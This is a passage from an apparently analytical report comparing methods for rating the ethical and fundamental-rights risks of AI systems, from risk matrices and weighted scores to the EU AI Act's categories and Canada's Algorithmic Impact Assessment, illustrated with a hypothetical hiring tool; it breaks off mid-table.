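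Cox's conditions assume that the true size of a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. A designer who puts grave, unlikely wrongs in the top level breaks these conditions, but she may be right to do so if she rejects that assumption. Breaking them therefore doesn't necessarily justify rejecting the matrix. However, she can't then claim that her levels reflect expected harm, and Cox's complaints about poor resolution and ambiguous categories still apply.

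Defenders of the matrix value the discussion it prompts more than the rating. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, writes that matrices promote robust discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating itself, and help keep a workshop on track. Vatanpour and colleagues agree that filling in a matrix can make staff think about what might go wrong, as long as the result informs the decision rather than determining it. But an article from the publisher Wolters Kluwer argues that people should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and more time working out how an accident could happen and which controls would prevent it.

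Krisper wants to replace matrices altogether with probability distributions and measured quantities. That is good advice for risks such as oil leaks, but ethical severity can't be measured in this way, so an assessor may have to use some kind of ordered table. The defence that matrices help people discuss risks is plausible for a workshop where a recruiter and a former carer have to explain why one gave a harm a 2 and the other a 4. It hardly applies when one compliance officer fills in the matrix alone. Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions, so the claim that they help discussion rests mostly on practitioners' experience.

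### Weighted sums and the worst single harm

With a weighted sum, the assessor decides how much each component counts:

R = w × S + (1 − w) × L

S and L are the severity and likelihood ratings, and w is the weight of severity. With equal weights, discrimination scores 3 and each of the other harms scores 2.5. If severity counts for less than 40 percent, hidden union work overtakes discrimination. The order therefore depends on the weights, and choosing them is a separate problem. The formula also treats one step of severity as worth a fixed number of steps of likelihood. A grave harm keeps a fairly high score even when it is nearly impossible, which cannot happen when the ratings are multiplied.

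Some methods multiply first and use a weighted sum afterwards. The loan example in MediaLaws illustrates a method called FRIAct, which Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, designed for assessments under the AI Act. For each right, the assessor multiplies severity by probability, both on a scale from 1 to 10. She also fills in a questionnaire about the whole system, covering matters such as data quality and human oversight, and converts the result to a scale that goes up to 100. The final score for each right is:

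score = 0.3 × questionnaire + 0.7 × (severity × probability)

A system passes if it scores below 50, needs changes or monitoring from 50 to just under 75, and can't go ahead as planned at 75 or above. Cosentini and colleagues say the weights and cut-offs are arbitrary starting points.

In the loan example, human dignity had a severity of 6 despite its maximum intensity. The assessor gave the harm the lowest probability rating, 1, so the product is 6. The final score can't exceed 30 + 4.2 = 34.2, so the system passes on dignity however bad the questionnaire result is. A catastrophic and almost certain violation would contribute 70 points, and the best possible questionnaire result would add at most 3. The total would stay below 75, so the bank could keep the plan but would have to make changes.

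FRIAct partly remedies this by making some answers "blocking". For example, if nobody can override the system's decisions, or if nobody could correct unfair behaviour, the assessment stops until the developers change the design, whatever the score.

A more direct way to keep a grave harm from getting lost is to rate the system by its worst single harm:

R = max s(E)

The hiring tool then gets a 5 because of the possible discrimination, however many mild ratings it also has. But the rating also stays at 5 if the chain eliminates the other three risks, or if ten more appear. And since almost any system could conceivably do something terrible, nearly all would be at the top of the scale. To avoid this, the assessor has to leave out harms that are too unlikely to take seriously, and she then judges severity first and likelihood second.

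### Severity first or probability first

Gasiola and colleagues describe two rules for considering the components one at a time. Under a severity-first rule, the assessor rates severity, then estimates probability only for risks above a set threshold. This can save a lot of work because probabilities often take a lot of effort to estimate. Under a probability-first rule, the assessor starts with probability and considers severity only for risks that are likely enough.

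Suppose the severity threshold for the hiring tool is 4. Discrimination and theft pass it, and the assessor then checks whether either is improbable enough to disregard. If she decides that a 1 or 2 percent chance is too high for harms this severe, she rates the tool as high-risk. If she instead applied a probability threshold of 20 percent first, she would consider only the carers and the hidden union work. Their severities are 3 and 2, so she might rate the tool as medium-risk without ever assessing how severe discrimination would be.

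Gasiola and colleagues stress that the order matters because the two rules select different systems. They do so here because each rule applies a strict test first and a lenient one second. If a harm had to score at least 4 for severity and at least 2 for likelihood, the same harms would pass in either order (none, in this example), and the order would affect only the amount of work.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a severity-first approach. Their main evidence is its list of banned practices. With some exceptions, the Act prohibits the police from using live facial recognition and similar systems in public places, however unlikely a particular use is to harm anyone. If the legislature had considered only expected risk, a low enough probability of harm could have made the practice acceptable. Some other bans do mention probability. The Act prohibits systems that exploit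 people's vulnerabilities in certain ways if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues read this as a second test, which applies once the harm is severe enough to matter.

They find the same sequence in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring. The legislature chose uses that could have severe effects, and a provider can then argue that its system poses no significant risk in practice. They add that probability could matter even where a system interferes with the core of a right. If such interference were very unlikely, strict duties might be enough without a ban.

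The bans are good evidence against expected risk with a modest severity scale, but they don't rule out expected risk altogether. In the earlier table, discrimination came first once each step of severity was ten times as bad as the last. A legislature that considered mass surveillance bad enough could reach the same bans by multiplying severity by likelihood. The argument from the high-risk list is weaker, because a provider may be able to claim the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk by showing that the harm would be mild rather than improbable. Gasiola and colleagues themselves cite this exemption as an example of how the legislature ranks severity.

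Severity-first is still the safer rule for an assessor who has only ordered ratings, because it doesn't require her to know how many times worse discrimination is than hidden union work. Its weakness, the opposite of expected risk's, is that a mild harm affecting thousands of people may never pass the severity threshold. To guard against this, the assessor should rate the severity of the harm to everyone it affects, as well as to a single applicant, before she applies the threshold.

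She also has to decide where to count the tool's benefits. Gasiola and colleagues combine the severity-first approach with a balancing test, which weighs the risk against the system's purpose, and the reduction in risk from regulation against the costs of regulation. The outcome of this test influences the risk level itself. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) separates the two steps more clearly, using likelihood and severity to determine the size of the risk before the balancing begins. Separating them makes the result of an organisation's own assessment easier to interpret, because if the rating already includes benefits, "medium" could mean a moderate harm or a grave one that saves the chain a lot of money.

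### The hiring tool under every rule

The table below applies each rule to the same four harms. For the two rules that multiply ratings, the last column shows the sum of the four products.

| Rule | Harm that comes first | Result for the whole tool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected risk, severity counted as 1 to 5 | Hidden union work | 1.78 points a year |
| Expected risk, each severity step ten times as bad | Discrimination | 149.5 points a year |
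| Multiplied ratings, 1 to 5 | Carers and hidden union work, tied | 21 out of 100 |
| Multiplied ratings, each step doubled | Discrimination | 40 out of 1,024 |
| Matrix that meets Cox's conditions | Carers and hidden union work, if either is above low | Medium at most |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Discrimination | 3 out of 5 for the highest-scoring harm |
| Worst single harm, by severity | Discrimination | 5 out of 5 |
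| Severity first | Discrimination | High |
| Probability first | Carers | Medium |

Discrimination ranks first under five of the nine rules, and either the carers or the hidden union work ranks first under the other four. When the assessor switches to doubling steps, discrimination rises to the top of the list even though the tool's total falls from 21 percent of the maximum to about 4 percent.

A provider that wants a low rating could therefore get one without changing any judgement about the tool. Gasiola and colleagues call such manoeuvres "risk hacking" and expect them wherever providers and deployers may choose their own method. The chain can make risk hacking harder by fixing the rule before anyone rates the harms. It can also publish the separate ratings so that others can apply a different rule.

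### What a total hides

Even with a fixed rule, a total can hide a significant risk. The UC AI Council's *AI Risk Assessment Process*, a guide for administrative uses of AI at the University of California, lets each campus score risks from 1 to 5. It tells users to be wary of relying on the total because a low score for one factor may offset a high score for another.

The guide lists thirteen risks. A system that scores 5 on one of them and 1 on the other twelve has a total of 17. A system that scores 2 on all thirteen has a total of 26. Going by the totals, the university would worry more about the second system, which has no serious problem, than about the first, which might discriminate in hiring.

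Averages have the same effect. In FRIAct's questionnaire, the assessor averages the answers in each section and then averages the sections. If there were five sections of five questions each, and one answer was a 10 and all the others were 1, that answer's section would average 2.8 and the whole questionnaire would average 1.36, close to the best possible result.

Adding up levels is no better. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard on risk assessment which warns that risks in a matrix can't be aggregated, so nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. Under the University of California guide, a campus can instead mark each risk as absent, mitigated or unmitigated, and decide in advance which unmitigated risks require further discussion. If a supplier refuses to provide the information needed to judge a risk, the guide tells users to count the refusal as a risk.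 For the hiring tool, a provider's refusal to explain the scoring would be a separate entry.

A total can also hide who is harmed. Suppose former carers send 1,000 of the 10,000 applications, and the tool unfairly keeps 160 applicants a year off the shortlist, 40 of them carers. After an update the number falls to 120, but 80 are carers. The total has fallen by a quarter, but the carers' rate of unfair rejection has doubled from 4 to 8 percent, while everyone else's has fallen from about 1.3 to 0.4 percent.

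*AI Harmonics* (2025) keeps such groups of affected people separate by giving each one its own severity rank and recording how often each type of harm affects it. Only the order of the groups matters, so the assessor doesn't have to say how much worse off one group is than another. The method then summarizes the record for each type of harm as a measure of concentration based on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally income is distributed.

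For the supermarket chain, the record would probably be more useful than the condensed figure, because it would show that the update had moved the harm onto carers. The chain could also rule that no update may raise the rate of unfair rejection for any group, whatever happens to the total. This rule works for a group as large as the carers, but in a group that sends only twenty applications a year, one more unfair rejection raises the rate by 5 percentage points. The assessor would then have to read the applications to find out whether the tool had become worse.

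## Choosing weights and testing the model

Once the supermarket chain has fixed a rule for combining its ratings, someone still has to decide how much weight to give each kind of harm. Designers sometimes talk of "optimising" these weights. A weather forecaster can optimise a model by comparing its forecasts with the weather, but nobody knows the hiring tool's true risk level, so the designer of a risk model has to choose something else to optimise for.

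### What to optimise for

One option is to choose weights that match expert judgment, but the result depends on which experts are consulted. *AI Ethics* (2022) surveyed 99 AI practitioners and lawmakers from twenty countries. The two groups' views correlated overall but differed significantly on some principles, including fairness and freedom. A model tuned to practitioners' views might therefore give unfair rejection a different weight from one tuned to lawmakers' views.

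A designer can also tune the model to match reference cases, which are descriptions of systems whose risk levels a group has agreed on in advance. Anyone can then check the model case by case. But if the group assigned a case the wrong level, tuning the model to match it will build in the error.

Recorded harm is a more direct target because it concerns what happened to people. But the records seldom include unfair rejections by hiring tools, so a model tuned to those records could rate the tools as safe.

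Some designers aim for stable rankings, which don't change when someone slightly alters an input. Rankings that change too easily are hard to trust, but stability isn't enough, because a model that rates every system "medium" is stable but useless for telling higher-risk systems from lower-risk ones.

### Pairwise comparison

People find it hard to assign exact weights, such as 63 percent for discrimination. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, they compare two items at a time instead. A score of 1 means that the items are equally important, 3 that one is moderately more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so 3 becomes 1/3.

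*Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wang and Rangaiah, 2025) gives a worked example with three criteria. The table applies the example's numbers to three of the hiring tool's harms.

| | Discrimination | Loss of privacy | Loss of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of privacy | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss of autonomy | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1 |

To get the weights, the assessor multiplies the numbers in each row and takes the cube root, because there are three harms. This gives 2.47, 1.10 and 0.37. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.63, 0.28 and 0.09. (Saaty's own method uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three items.)

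The answers don't quite fit together. If discrimination is three times as important as privacy, and privacy four times as important as autonomy, then discrimination should be twelve times as important as autonomy. The assessor answered 5, and the scale stops at 9 anyway. Saaty's consistency ratio measures how serious such mismatches are:

CR = (λ − n) ÷ ((n − 1) × RI)

n is the number of items, and λ is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals n if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger if they aren't. RI is the average value of (λ − n) ÷ (n − 1) for random answers, which is 0.58 for three items. In this example λ is 3.086, so the ratio is about 0.07, within Saaty's limit of 0.1. If the assessor had called autonomy twice as important as discrimination, contradicting her other answers, the ratio would be 1.06, which is about the average for random answers.

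A low consistency ratio doesn't make the weights reasonable. If the assessor reversed every answer, autonomy would get a weight of 0.67 and discrimination 0.10, but the ratio would still be 0.07. The method also treats "moderately more important" as "three times as important", which the assessor may not have meant.

*ff4ERA* (2025) applies fuzzy AHP to a care robot that must decide whether to insist when its patient refuses her medicine. In this variant of AHP, each answer covers a range, so "moderate" runs from 2 to 4. The paper assumes a single expert for simplicity. The robot multiplies each risk's weight by its level and by a certainty factor, which reflects how much the expert trusts the evidence and the rule behind that level.

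| Ethical risk | Weight | Certainty | Risk level (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.573 | 0.632 | 78 | 28.25 |
| Loss of trust | 0.145 | 0.525 | 65 | 4.95 |
| Violation of autonomy | 0.282 | 0.648 | 25 | 4.57 |

The paper reports a consistency ratio of 0.69 and concludes that the expert's answers may need revising. That figure comes from an arithmetic error. The correct ratio is about 0.03, so the answers are consistent.

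Multiplying by certainty is a more serious problem. The 0.648 for autonomy is the certainty that the risk is *low*, so the autonomy score would rise if the expert became surer of this. For physical harm, less certainty lowers the score, so a robot would look safer the less its designers knew about the danger.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. The simplest method varies one input at a time. Suppose the supermarket chain is choosing between two versions of the hiring tool. On a scale from 1 to 5, version A scores 2 for discrimination, 4 for privacy and 3 for autonomy, and version B scores 3, 2 and 2. With the AHP weights, A totals 2.65 and B totals 2.63, so A looks slightly riskier. If the assessor had called discrimination "very strongly" rather than "strongly" more important than autonomy, A would total 2.60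 and B 2.66, which reverses the ranking. The chain should therefore treat the two totals as a tie and compare the separate ratings, where B's higher score for discrimination may decide the choice.

This kind of test can also expose faults in a model's design, even when the true risk is unknown. *ff4ERA* requires that a score never fall when a risk factor rises. When its designers gradually raised the severity of the patient's condition from 1 to 10, the score for physical harm dipped before it rose. They attribute the dip to overlap between the model's "medium" and "high" categories and suggest narrowing "medium".

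They also added random noise to the expert's answers 500 times, and physical harm kept the largest weight. The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on answers such as 3 and 5, so the test is weak evidence of what would happen with a different expert. Loss of trust ranks second, above autonomy, in the main results, which use fuzzy weights. The paper prints five of the noisy results, which use ordinary AHP weights, and autonomy ranks above trust in all of them. Ordinary weights also put autonomy second when no noise is added to the same answers, so switching between the two variants of the method is enough to change the order.

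A Sobol analysis varies all the inputs together and calculates how much of the variation in the score comes from each. In the paper's table, the weight and the certainty factor together account for about 42 percent of the variation, and the four measurements of the patient's condition for about 34 percent. The rest comes from interactions, mostly among the four measurements. The most influential input is the certainty factor in the table but the weight in the text. With interactions included, the patient's condition accounts for more than half of the variation in the score for physical harm, and the expert's opinions for about two fifths. These shares also depend on how far the designers let each input vary.

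### Asking more people

Surveying more people makes the weights depend less on any one person. In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), students compared six concerns (privacy, autonomy, fairness, accuracy, transparency and benefit to learning) in fifteen pairs and chose the one in each pair that worried them more. This is easier than AHP because students don't have to say how much more one concern worries them than the other, but turning their choices into weights requires an assumption about how a concern's weight relates to how often it is chosen.

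Repeated anonymous rounds can produce weights as well as probability estimates. Saeri and colleagues used such rounds to survey 272 AI experts, who estimated probabilities and also rated how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90 percent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent were exactly on it. Among ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81 percent met this standard, compared with only 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". A panel may therefore agree easily about extreme cases but remain divided over moderate ones, where an assessor most needs guidance.

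Saeri and colleagues consider the disagreement about vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle it, but they consider the disagreement about responsibility largely a matter of values. The weights of ethical harms are also mostly a matter of values, since no further data will show how many privacy violations equal one case of discrimination. If more rounds bring the panel's weights closer together, the result is a compromise that people may find acceptable rather than a measurement.

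A consensus rule can also hide the view of the person with the most relevant experience. Suppose twenty panellists rate the importance of unfairness to people with career gaps. Thirteen give it a 1, six give it a 2 and one, a former carer, gives it a 5. The panel meets both parts of the rule, but the chain would do better to read her reasons before adopting a weight of 1.

The wording of the question also affects how risks rank. When Saeri and colleagues asked for the three risks that worried people most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth out of 24, but it ranked twentieth by severity. Part of the gap may be due to who answered, because everyone could name top concerns but experts rated severity only in their own fields.

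### Fitting weights to reference cases

A designer can also infer the weights from people's ratings of whole systems. *AI-Ethics by Design* (2021) did this with a survey of the German population. Respondents rated descriptions of AI systems that satisfied different combinations of ethical principles. The study used linear regression to find the weights that best reproduced each respondent's ratings, then averaged them across respondents. Accountability had the highest average weight, with explainability slightly behind, and the weights were fairly even overall. These weights reflect what makes people approve of a system, which may differ from what makes it dangerous.

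Linear regression treats the steps of the rating scale as equal. Ordinal regression doesn't make this assumption about the risk levels. It calculates a weighted score for each system and estimates the thresholds between levels along with the weights:

P(level j or lower) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score − t_j))

Here t_j is the threshold above level j. Suppose the score is 1.5 × severity + 0.5 × likelihood, with thresholds at 5 (between low and medium) and 8 (between medium and high). A system with a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 2 scores 7, and the model gives it a 12 percent chance of being low-risk, 61 percent medium and 27 percent high. Software fits the model by searching for the weights and thresholds that make the agreed levels of the reference cases most probable. The designer doesn't have to specify how much worse "high" is than "medium", but the formula still treats the steps of the severity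 rating as equal unless the designer gives each step its own weight.

Every extra weight requires more reference cases. With ten criteria and two thresholds, the computer can adjust twelve numbers to match the risk levels of only twelve cases. It can probably match them all, even if the panel assigned the levels at random. This is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its examples. If the three high-risk cases all happened to analyse video, the model might give video a large weight and rate the hiring tool, which analyses only text, as low-risk.

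To detect overfitting, the designer tests the model on cases that weren't used to fit it. With only twelve cases, she can leave one out, fit the model to the other eleven, predict the risk level of the omitted case, and repeat this for each case. If the model gets ten of the twelve right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 98 percent. She should also compare the model with always guessing the most common level, which would get nine right if nine of the cases were high-risk.

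Held-out cases must differ substantially from the cases used to tune the model. If the twelve cases include three versions of the same hiring tool, leaving one out tests very little. The test also loses its value if the designer keeps changing the model until it passes. Because the same panel usually sets the levels of all the cases, even a perfect result shows only that the model predicts the panel's opinions.

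### AI Harmonics

*AI Harmonics*, published in September 2025, starts from records of harm in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. In March and April 2024, invited experts noted the type of harm in each incident and who suffered it, producing 816 annotations, sometimes several for the same incident. The study sorted the annotations into nine categories of harm and nine groups of affected people or organisations.

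The method ranks categories by severity, which the study based on who is harmed. From least to most severe, the groups are artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. "Subjects" are people, such as patients and students, who are the target of a system but have little or no control over it. Any harm to an investor therefore counts as more severe than any harm to a patient. The paper describes the order as illustrative and invites users to replace it, but its main results depend on this one.

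For each category, the method draws a curve. The horizontal axis shows the cumulative share of annotations, starting with the lowest-ranked group, and the vertical axis shows the group's rank divided by nine. The index, called AIH, is the area under the curve. With nine groups, a little algebra reduces it to:

AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ 9

If half the annotations in a category concerned users (rank 6) and half concerned vulnerable groups (rank 7), the average rank would be 6.5 and the index 0.67. The assessor only ranks the groups, but averaging the ranks treats all the steps between them as equal.

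The method adapts the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Economists calculate it from the Lorenz curve, a running total of income shares that starts with the poorest people. *AI Harmonics* replaces this running total with the severity rank and calls the result a "pseudo-Gini" index, which no longer measures concentration. The index would be 0.94 if all the harm in a category fell on the general public but 0.06 if it all fell on artists, although the harm would be just as concentrated.

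The paper compares its index with the Criticality Index, a cybersecurity measure that is also based on the average rank, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It derives the relationship between the two, which for nine groups is AIH = 8/9 × CI + 1/18, and treats their strong correlation as support for the new index. However, the correlation confirms only that the arithmetic is correct, because two rescaled versions of the same number always correlate perfectly.

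The table shows the results, with the lowest and highest values each category could get if the nine groups were in a different order.

| Category of harm | AIH | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
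| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The paper concludes that political and physical harms need attention most urgently. Political harms come first because they fall mostly on the groups at the top of the severity order. Reversing that order would change every score to 1 minus its present value, so political harm would drop to last with 0.15 and financial harm would rise to first with 0.49. The paper also notes that physical harms can be life-threatening, which is a good reason to take them seriously, but the calculation doesn't include danger to life.

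The study tested the ranking's stability in two ways. First, it randomly swapped neighbouring groups in the severity order one, two or five times. The category rankings barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 or more. These changes were modest, since reversing the order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps. Second, the study randomly deleted between 10 and 80 percent of the annotations. Deleting up to 20 percent moved the scores by a few hundredths, and even after deleting 80 percent, the highest and lowest categories kept their ranks. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on a few annotations. But random deletion can't show the effect of reporting bias, because the incidents that never reach a repository aren't missing at random.

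### Whether to rank by concentration

Even a true measure of concentration would be a poor basis for deciding which harm to deal with first. Like any measure based on shares, AIH doesn't account for the amount of harm. Suppose a category contains ten incidents, all affecting the general public, and so has an index of 0.94. If 90 more incidents then affect workers, the index falls to 0.54 and the category drops down the list, even though more harm has been done.

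The study's own data show a similar effect. Human rights and civil liberties had the highest annotation counts of any category (40 for vulnerable groups and 39 for users), but it still ties for sixth place out of nine.

Concentration is useful instead for finding out who bears the harm. The last column of the table does measure concentration, because the highest possible value depends only on how unevenly the annotations are spread across the groups. Political and physical harms tie for the highest figure in that column. For the hiring tool, a high figure might show that most unfair rejections fall on carers, and the chain could then look for a safeguard that helps them. To decide whether unfair rejection matters more than stolen résumés, the chain would still need to know how many people each harm affects and how badly.

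*AI Harmonics* can also use severity ratings of individual incidents instead of group ranks. This would stop a trivial harm to the public from outranking a patient's death. The index would then reflect the average severity of recorded incidents, which is easier to defend, but it would still not account for how many there were.

### Checking ratings against later harm

If a model's ratings have predictive validity, systems it rates high-risk should later do more harm than those it rates low-risk. To test this, an assessor has to record the ratings before anyone uses the systems, define in advance what counts as harm and over what period, and monitor every system for harm equally closely. Otherwise, the high-risk systems may appear more harmful only because people watch them more closely.

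Safeguards distort the comparison in the other direction. If a high rating leads the supermarket chain to add a second reader who prevents most unfair rejections, the rating will look too high because the chain acted on it. The assessor can reduce this problem by testing the rating of the residual risk, which already accounts for the second reader.

Such a test also needs many systems. If serious harm occurs each year in 2 percent of low-risk systems and 6 percent of high-risk ones, an assessor needs about 370 systems of each kind for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. No single company is likely to have that many, but a regulator that collects assessments and incident reports might. The regulator would also need consistent ratings of how severe each incident was. *AI Harmonics* cites research showing that editors of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different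 severity ratings.

Neither *ff4ERA* nor *AI Harmonics* compares its ratings with later harm. The care robot's scores come from an invented scenario. The AIAAIC ranking could be tested against incidents after April 2024, but this would show only whether the same groups keep appearing in the records.

Saeri and colleagues find their experts' estimates broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten. This compares forecasts only with other forecasts, and a factor of ten is the difference between a 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. But the experts' estimates have a definite end date, September 2030, and stated thresholds such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Researchers will then be able to check how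 many of the 24 risks led to a catastrophe, although one five-year period can't show whether a 10 percent estimate for any single risk was right.

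## Drawing the lines between risk levels

A score or a list of rated harms has no consequences until somebody sets the thresholds between risk levels. Governments have done this in two main ways. The European Union sorts AI systems into categories, mostly by how they are used. Canada's federal government adds up points from a questionnaire and assigns each system a level based on which band its total falls in.

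### Levels set by category

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four risk levels. A provider finds its system's level mostly by checking the system against lists.

| Level | Which systems | What follows | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Nine listed practices, such as social scoring | A ban | 2 February 2025 for eight, 2 December 2026 for the ninth |
| High, by use | Listed uses, such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 |
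| High, by product | Safety components of certain regulated products, or AI systems that are such products, if the law requires an outside check | The same duties | 2 August 2028 |
| Limited | Systems such as chatbots and image generators | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026, with four more months for some older systems |
| Minimal | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct | None |

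Gasiola and colleagues leave out the limited-risk level because some legal scholars don't consider it a distinct level. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for instance, could be subject to both the high-risk requirements and the requirement to tell people that it is a machine.

Lists make the levels predictable. The provider of the hiring tool can see that recruitment is on the high-risk list, and encryption or clean data cannot offset this. But a list covers only the uses that legislators thought of, so a harmful new use may carry no high-risk duties until the Commission adds it. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the Commission must first find that the new use poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. The existing entries therefore serve as reference cases for later ones.

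Lists also cover harmless systems. A program that converts scanned résumés into a standard format is used in recruitment, but it may not influence who gets an interview.

### The exception for systems without significant risk

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider treat a system with a listed use as not high-risk if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and fits at least one of four descriptions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications. It may improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter. It may look for unusual patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's grades, as long as it doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating documents before someone assesses them.

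These descriptions cover how much a system influences a decision, which is only a rough guide to how bad or how likely a harm is. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act gives no general criteria for a "significant" risk.

The hiring tool remains high-risk even if its provider argues that it does only preparatory work because a recruiter decides whom to interview. The exception for preparatory work never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they use personal data to evaluate things such as performance at work, and the tool does this when it scores applicants by their resemblance to successful employees. That seems the right result, given that about 8,000 of the 10,000 applications probably go unread.

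For other systems, the provider applies the exception itself. It has to document its reasoning before it sells the system, show the document to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Article 80* page, a national authority that has good reason to doubt the provider's classification evaluates the system and, if it finds a high risk, orders the provider to meet the high-risk duties. The provider faces a fine if it doesn't comply in time, or if the authority establishes that it misclassified the system to avoid those duties. That motive may be hard to prove because there is no definition of a significant risk.

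### The 2026 amendment and the missing guidelines

Providers of systems on the high-risk list originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the deadline because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the duties that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

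The amendment also changed some of the boundaries between risk levels. It banned AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that create child sexual abuse material. It narrowed the product route to high risk by excluding AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency. A program that predicts where a lift should wait would normally not be high-risk, but one that keeps the doors from closing on a passenger would be. The first program would still count as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure could endanger people. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

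Providers that use the Article 6(3) exception still have to register their systems, but they submit less information. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, negotiators restored mandatory registration in their May 2026 deal.

The Act also required the European Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. The compliance company Secure Privacy gives the deadline as 2 February 2026. The Commission missed it and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. Until then, providers with borderline systems have to choose a risk level using the draft. The final guidelines won't be binding,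 since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

### Levels set by score

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions about their clients, such as whether someone receives a benefit. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last modified in May 2026, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Each answer to a risk question adds points to a "raw impact score".

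| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

A score of up to 25 percent of the maximum puts the system at Level I, "little to no impact". Level II runs from 26 to 50 percent, Level III from 51 to 75 percent, and Level IV, "very high impact", starts at 76 percent. Departments must do more at higher levels, such as arranging a more demanding peer review or involving people more closely in decisions.

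The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give a raw score of 30, about 18 percent of the current maximum, to a system that helps manage a claims workload. This score puts the system at Level I, where the department needs no peer review and doesn't have to notify the people affected.

A score can reflect far more about a system than a list of uses can. Its weakness, which it shares with other totals, is that a good answer in one area can offset a bad one in another. The data area can contribute more points than the impact area. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 52, or 31 percent, and be placed at Level II, "moderate impact". A grave effect on people therefore can't raise a system to Level III by itself, though few real systems would have such lopsided scores.

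Another weakness is the rule for missing information. If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it has to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for questions about risk it can make a system seem less risky than it is. For example, a system with 90 points is at 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department can't answer two risk questions worth 6 points together, the score drops to 84, just under 50 percent, and the system moves to Level II.

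The percentages also depend on the version of the questionnaire. The *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes an earlier version with 51 risk questions and 34 on safeguards. If new questions raised the maximum score from, say, 150 to 169, an unchanged system that scored 80 both times would fall from 53 to 47 percent, and so from Level III to Level II. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the tool calls it a work in progress.

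### Credit for safeguards

The 41 questions about safeguards cover consultation, data quality, privacy, and procedural fairness, which includes reasons for decisions and a way to challenge them. They are worth up to 77 points. If a system earns at least 80 percent of these points (62, if scores are whole numbers), the tool deducts 15 percent from its raw score. Otherwise it deducts nothing.

Suppose a department plans a system to screen housing grant applications, and the system has a raw score of 95. The table compares it with two other systems.

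| System | Raw score | Safeguard points | Score after deduction | Percent of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing grant | 95 | 61 | 95 | 56.2 | III |
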